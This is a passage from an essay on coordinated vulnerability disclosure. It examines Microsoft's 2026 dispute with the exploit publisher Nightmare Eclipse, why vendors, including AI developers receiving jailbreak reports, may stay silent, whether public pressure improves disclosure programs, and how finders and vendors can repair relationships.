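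The reaction made Microsoft retreat within a week. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure law, wrote that the community was "not having it". Katie Moussouris, who had helped Microsoft retire the phrase "responsible disclosure", objected to its return because "no vendor uses that term unless they want to call someone irresponsible." Jericho (2026), in *MSRC; Tell The Whole Story Please*, accused Microsoft's security response center of ignoring its own history. According to The Stack, the finder wrote on May 29 that several researchers had been in touch and some had handed over flaws for free.

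In its second statement, on June 1, Microsoft said it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research", though it would work with the police when someone broke the law and caused real harm, according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*. Microsoft admitted that "some interactions have fallen short" but didn't address the finder's complaints that it had deleted the finder's account for reporting flaws, withheld bounty payments and removed a credit from at least one advisory. A spokesperson later said that the company doesn't remove such accounts and couldn't tell which one the finder meant. SecurityWeek reported that the finder replied to the June statement by suggesting that Microsoft had in fact filed legal action.

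Many accounts, including Barton-Cooper and Gleave's, describe Nightmare Eclipse as an independent researcher. In September, Nightmare Eclipse claimed to be Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of the response center. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) summarizes his story, most of which rests on his word alone. Naceri says Microsoft told him in September 2024 that it was dismissing him for putting customers at risk by sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders, but never said whom he had told or when. He turned down a settlement offer that had reached €55,000 plus a year's salary, and sued in Germany. He says the court upheld the dismissal and the case cost him more than $200,000. He presents the exploits as a protest and says "it was never about the bounties". Microsoft had not responded publicly when Burnel wrote.

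Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the six flaws as a cautionary example of what happens when vendors make excessive legal threats or break their commitments. Microsoft's public warning came after all six, which doesn't fit the explanation about legal threats. The claim about broken commitments depends on complaints that nobody outside the dispute has confirmed. If Naceri's later account is right, the quarrel began with a dismissal rather than a mishandled report, so better triage might not have prevented it.

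Even if Microsoft treated Naceri badly, Windows users had done nothing to him. Attackers used three of his Defender exploits after he released them, according to TechSpot's *New Windows zero-day turns Microsoft's own security fix into a path*. His grievance also doesn't explain why he published exploits for products from three other companies, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*.

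Naceri could have publicly criticized Microsoft's treatment of him and still sent the flaws through an intermediary. When Microsoft set out its version of coordinated disclosure in 2010, it said that finders could report through CERT/CC or another coordinator they trusted, or sell a flaw to a service that would pass it on. Naceri knew at least one such service, the Zero Day Initiative, which had credited him with finding flaws since 2020.

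Microsoft's reaction seems to have made things worse. Its warning won sympathy for someone who was endangering its customers, and apparently brought him more flaws to publish. The company also deleted his GitHub account, Burnel reports, yet in November he released another Windows exploit on GitHub, again on the day of the monthly updates. Microsoft could have described the danger and listed the available protections without mentioning its crimes unit. By the June updates, it had issued patches or advice for four of the six flaws, which helped customers more than the warning did.

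Microsoft's situation differs from that of a hosted agent vendor because Microsoft couldn't protect everyone with a single fix. But a vendor of AI agents could easily repeat Microsoft's mistake of responding to one hostile finder in words that alarm other finders.

### Why a vendor may not want to acknowledge a report

A company can have reasons to stay silent even when its staff would like to help. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and admitting that someone found a general jailbreak undermines that claim. An acknowledgment can also become evidence in a lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence."

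They infer that a company may prefer to leave a jailbreak report unanswered, and point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI later withdrew its support after public criticism. The episode is good evidence that liability worries AI companies, but much weaker evidence that liability is why a company left any particular report unanswered. An understaffed safety team would explain xAI's silence toward Barton-Cooper equally well.

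Not replying to a report may do little to protect a company, because the finder keeps a dated copy and a court may think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated it. The company can also acknowledge a report without admitting a flaw. For example, it can write "We have received your report and will tell you our assessment by June 12," which gives the finder a date to rely on. Lawyers should review riskier statements, such as an estimate of how many customers lost data, but they don't need to approve every acknowledgment.

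Regulation can make a company more or less cooperative with researchers. The EU's requirement to report exploited flaws within 24 hours gives a nervous company a reason to be careful about what it writes down, but it also makes it risky to leave researchers' reports unread.

### Whether public pressure improves programs

Several companies improved their procedures after public embarrassment. Lovable apologized and changed its triage, and Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak program after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5.

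An improvement that follows criticism might have happened without it. Neef and colleagues checked the 40 companies in Germany's main stock index, the DAX, in 2023 and again in January 2025. The share with some arrangement for receiving reports rose from 50 percent to more than 90 percent. (They counted ten new disclosure programs and 25 new security.txt files, so some companies presumably added only a contact address.) At least 37 companies had an arrangement by 2025, including about 17 of the 20 that had none in 2023. Suppose a finder had published an angry article about one of those 20 in 2023. Even if the article had no effect, the company would have had about an 85 percent chance of improving by January 2025, and the finder would probably have attributed the improvement to the article.

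Companies that answered the researchers' questions said they adopted these arrangements partly because of legal obligations, including the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2, another EU security law. Only a fifth of the companies answered, and a company may prefer to say it was preparing for a law than to admit that a critic shamed it into acting. But new laws affect many companies at once, so they are a more likely explanation for such a broad rise than scattered bad publicity.

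There are other reasons to be cautious about crediting bad press for a company's reforms. People remember the companies that changed after a scandal and forget those that didn't. A serious flaw can also cause both the bad press and the reform, in which case a private report might have led to the same reform. And pressure from a government that can suspend a product is very different from pressure from a finder's blog post, so the Anthropic case is weak evidence on whether finders should publish more aggressively.

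The evidence that publicity caused a change is stronger when the change follows very quickly and the company itself explains it. Lovable repaired its flaw within hours of the public post and attributed its new triage rules to that incident. Perplexity said it disabled the disputed feature in Comet because of the publicity. These cases show that publication can get a company's attention, but they don't show whether either company treated the next private report better. To find out, someone would have to compare how companies handled later reports after public criticism with how similar companies that weren't criticized handled theirs.

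### Repairing a relationship

Even a careful vendor will mishandle some reports, so both sides need a way to keep working together afterward. If a vendor mishandles one report in ten at random, and the finder leaves after the first mistake, the chance that they are still working together after ten reports is 35 percent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the finder forgives one mistake, the chance rises to 74 percent (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.74). Forgiving every mistake would remove the vendor's reason to improve, so it makes sense to forgive a mistake that the vendor has explained and corrected.

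The vendor should begin with the particular case. Microsoft's admission that some interactions had fallen short was too general for anyone to check. Lovable's promise to re-examine earlier reports was specific enough for the finders who had sent them to check. A vendor should also:

- reopen a report that it closed wrongly, and restore any credit or payment it owes;
- name a person responsible for the case, and keep a written history that a successor can follow;
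- give written reasons when it disagrees about severity, and offer an outside opinion if the finder still objects;
- withdraw any legal threat in writing, and say what testing it permits from now on.

It shouldn't make the repair of a flaw depend on the finder's silence or apology, because users need the repair whoever was at fault.

The finder can use the next report to test the relationship, sending it privately with a normal deadline and keeping to that deadline even if the vendor is rude. If direct contact is no longer possible, CERT/CC can pass messages. Any factual error in the earlier article needs a correction as visible as the original claim. Complaints about money, credit or employment should go in a separate letter or article. The finder also shouldn't time publication to cause the company the most trouble, as Naceri appears to have done.

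The signs that a relationship has recovered appear in the next few reports: a person replies by the promised date, the vendor explains its decisions, and the finder comes back. A friendly statement from either side is poor evidence. A vendor can track how long finders wait for a first reply from a person, how many closed reports it reopens on appeal, and what share of finders send a second report. These measures can mislead when there are few finders. For example, if 4 of 10 finders returned before a reform and 6 of 10 after it, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about a third of the time, given ten returns among the 20 finders.

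A fall in the number of angry articles may also mean that finders are happier, or that they have signed nondisclosure agreements or stopped testing the product. To find out which, the vendor can check whether valid private reports keep arriving and ask finders who have stopped reporting why they stopped. The vendor can also check later publications. If a finder and a vendor each publish a timeline of the same case and the dates match, they are at least working from the same facts, even if they still disagree about how serious the flaw was.
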